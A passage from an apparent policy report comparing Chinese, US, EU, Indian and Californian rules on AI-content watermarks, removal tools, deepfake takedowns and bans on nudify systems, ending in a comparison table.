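China forbids maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding a label, and forbids supplying tools to do so. Five months after the ban began, Xinhua reporters still found removal tools openly advertised from 9.9 yuan, about \$1.40, and custom services costing thousands of yuan. OCPL lists other tools on the shopping site Taobao and on GitHub, and adds that some AI companies' own editing tools will erase the visible labels those companies put on their images. Xinhua also reports that experts want clearer penalties. The measures set no penalties themselves and refer to other laws instead.

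The EU has no comparable ban, and neither does California, where legislators dropped one from AB 853. Edwards concludes that Guillaume Meyer, who developed a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark, has not breached the AI Act, because its marking duties fall only on providers. He might have breached Anthropic's terms of use. A British offence of making hacking tools requires intent, which she thinks would be difficult to prove. According to IPTC, the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories not to remove existing metadata marks when someone feeds a marked file into their systems. When a user asks a signatory's image editor to improve a picture, the editor must therefore keep the picture's Content Credentials as far as is technically feasible.

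The United States has the longest record with a ban of this kind. Since 1998 the Digital Millennium Copyright Act has prohibited both breaking DRM and supplying tools mainly designed to break it. The ban worked against identifiable companies such as 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software in ordinary shops and closed in 2004 after courts ordered it to stop. It did not stop the spread of free code. Courts barred the hacker magazine *2600* from publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, but copies stayed available elsewhere. A ban on mark removers would probably work the same way. App stores would drop them, but fraudsters would still find them on GitHub.

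The act also deterred legitimate research on watermarks. In 2000 the music industry invited the public to try removing several audio watermarks, and a team led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten succeeded. When the team planned to present its methods in 2001, the industry warned the researchers by letter that they could face legal action, and they withdrew the paper. They published it later that year, after suing. A broad ban on removing marks could create a similar risk for tests like those that showed how easily paraphrasing removes SynthID-Text. Ordinary people would need protection too, since they can delete a mark by accident, for example with a privacy tool that strips location data. China's ban protects them by applying only to malicious acts, but this makes violations harder to prove.

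A ban on removing marks can also push misusers towards unmarked models. In the earlier worked example, 25 of every 100 misusers of marked models removed the mark, 15 switched, and the marking rule cut harm by 5.5%. If a ban stops ten of the 25 from removing the mark and all ten leave it in place, the cut in harm grows to 6.1%. If five of the ten switch to an unmarked model instead, the cut shrinks to 3.3%. On those numbers, the ban increases harm if more than about one in nine of the people it stops switch.

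Removal of a mark may be more useful as evidence. Edwards expects consumer protection authorities and copyright lawyers to treat proof that someone used a removal tool as "quite a smoking gun". A court already trying a fraud could take that proof as a sign of intent, and honest users who lost a mark by accident would not be at risk.

### Laws against the act itself

Under a law that punishes the harmful act, an offender is guilty whichever model they used. The US Take It Down Act, in force since May 2025, makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether it is real or a "digital forgery". Offenders face up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since May 2026, platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission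 enforces this duty.

The act does not punish someone who makes a fake and keeps it private. A fake also counts as a forgery only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic image. A defendant could argue that a visible "AI-generated" label means the fake does not meet this definition, although the label does little to reduce the harm to the victim. A duty to add visible marks could therefore conflict with the act in some cases.

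Early evidence on the act's effect is discouraging. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found more deepfake posts than expected on three other sites in the months after the House passed the act and MrDeepfakes closed. Their data end before the 48-hour removal rule took effect, so they do not show whether it helps. Deepfake posting can still move to sites that ignore American law, where a smaller audience may reduce the harm without ending it.

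Like India's deadlines, the 48-hour rule encourages platforms to delete images when in doubt. A platform risks a penalty for leaving up an unlawful image but faces no liability for removing a lawful one in good faith. This harms people who post lawful nudity or news photographs.

The EU has gone after the tools. The AI Omnibus, the amendment that gave older systems extra time to start marking, also added a ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, the list of prohibited practices. Since 2 December 2026 it has covered AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate depictions of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The ban has three parts:

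- nobody may put a system on the EU market for the purpose of making such content;
- nobody may put one on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent it;
- nobody may use a system professionally to make it.

Fines for prohibited practices reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms. These maximums are more than double those for failing to mark.

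A nudify site falls under the first part, whichever model it runs. The second part would apply to a service like Grok as it worked in early January, when users could get sexualised images of strangers on request. It is still unclear how much protection counts as reasonable, particularly for open-weight systems, whose safeguards users can remove. The AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover prohibited practices. However, the ban applies to systems, so someone who publishes only weights may fall outside it, much as they do under the marking duty. The third part does not cover private individuals who make fakes at home, because they are not professional users. National criminal law has to deal with them, and a separate EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing such fakes by June 2027.

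The ban suits this kind of misuse better than a mark does. It also gives hosting companies, payment firms and app stores a clear legal reason to drop nudify services. Some users will move to sites outside the EU's reach or run a model themselves, but the extra effort may deter casual users. The ban barely affects honest users, unless providers respond by refusing to generate lawful nudes, medical images or art.

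Fraud and election interference were already illegal before generative AI. After the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire in January 2024, the Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind them, \$6 million for falsifying the caller's number. Investigators traced the calls through telephone companies, and the fine would have been the same if the voice had come from an open-weight model. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted Kramer of criminal charges, so even a well-documented case can fail. Chinese police also pursue the false content itself. They punished a man in Henan for posting an AI-made video of a car crash, and most offenders in the same group of cases received administrative penalties. Police who can punish rumours about companies can also punish truthful critics, so such a broad offence places a heavy burden on ordinary users.

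Offenders can still protect themselves by switching to a model they run at home, because prosecutors then have no provider account records to help identify them.

### How the rules compare

The ratings below are judgements. "Displacement" means the effect on misusers' incentive to leave marked models for unmarked ones.

| Rule | Displacement | Burden on ordinary users | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
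| Platforms read and keep marks (California) | Increases it | Low | High for metadata, from January 2027 |
| Platforms also flag suspected AI content (China) | Reduces it slightly | High, because of false flags | Medium: in force, but detectors miss a lot |
| Platforms remove unlawful fakes quickly (India, US) | Little effect | Medium to high, because of wrongful removals | High: in force in both countries |
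| Cameras sign real footage (California) | Little effect until nearly all footage is signed | Low at first, then high for people without signatures | Low: from 2028, and only on new devices |
| Bans on removal tools (China) | Increases it slightly | Medium, unless limited to malicious removal | Medium: easy to pass, hard to enforce |
| Penalties for publishing sexual fakes (US) | Little effect | Low | High: in force since May 2025 |
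| Ban on systems that make sexual fakes (EU) | Little effect, though some users will move offshore | Low | Medium: in force since December 2026 and untested |
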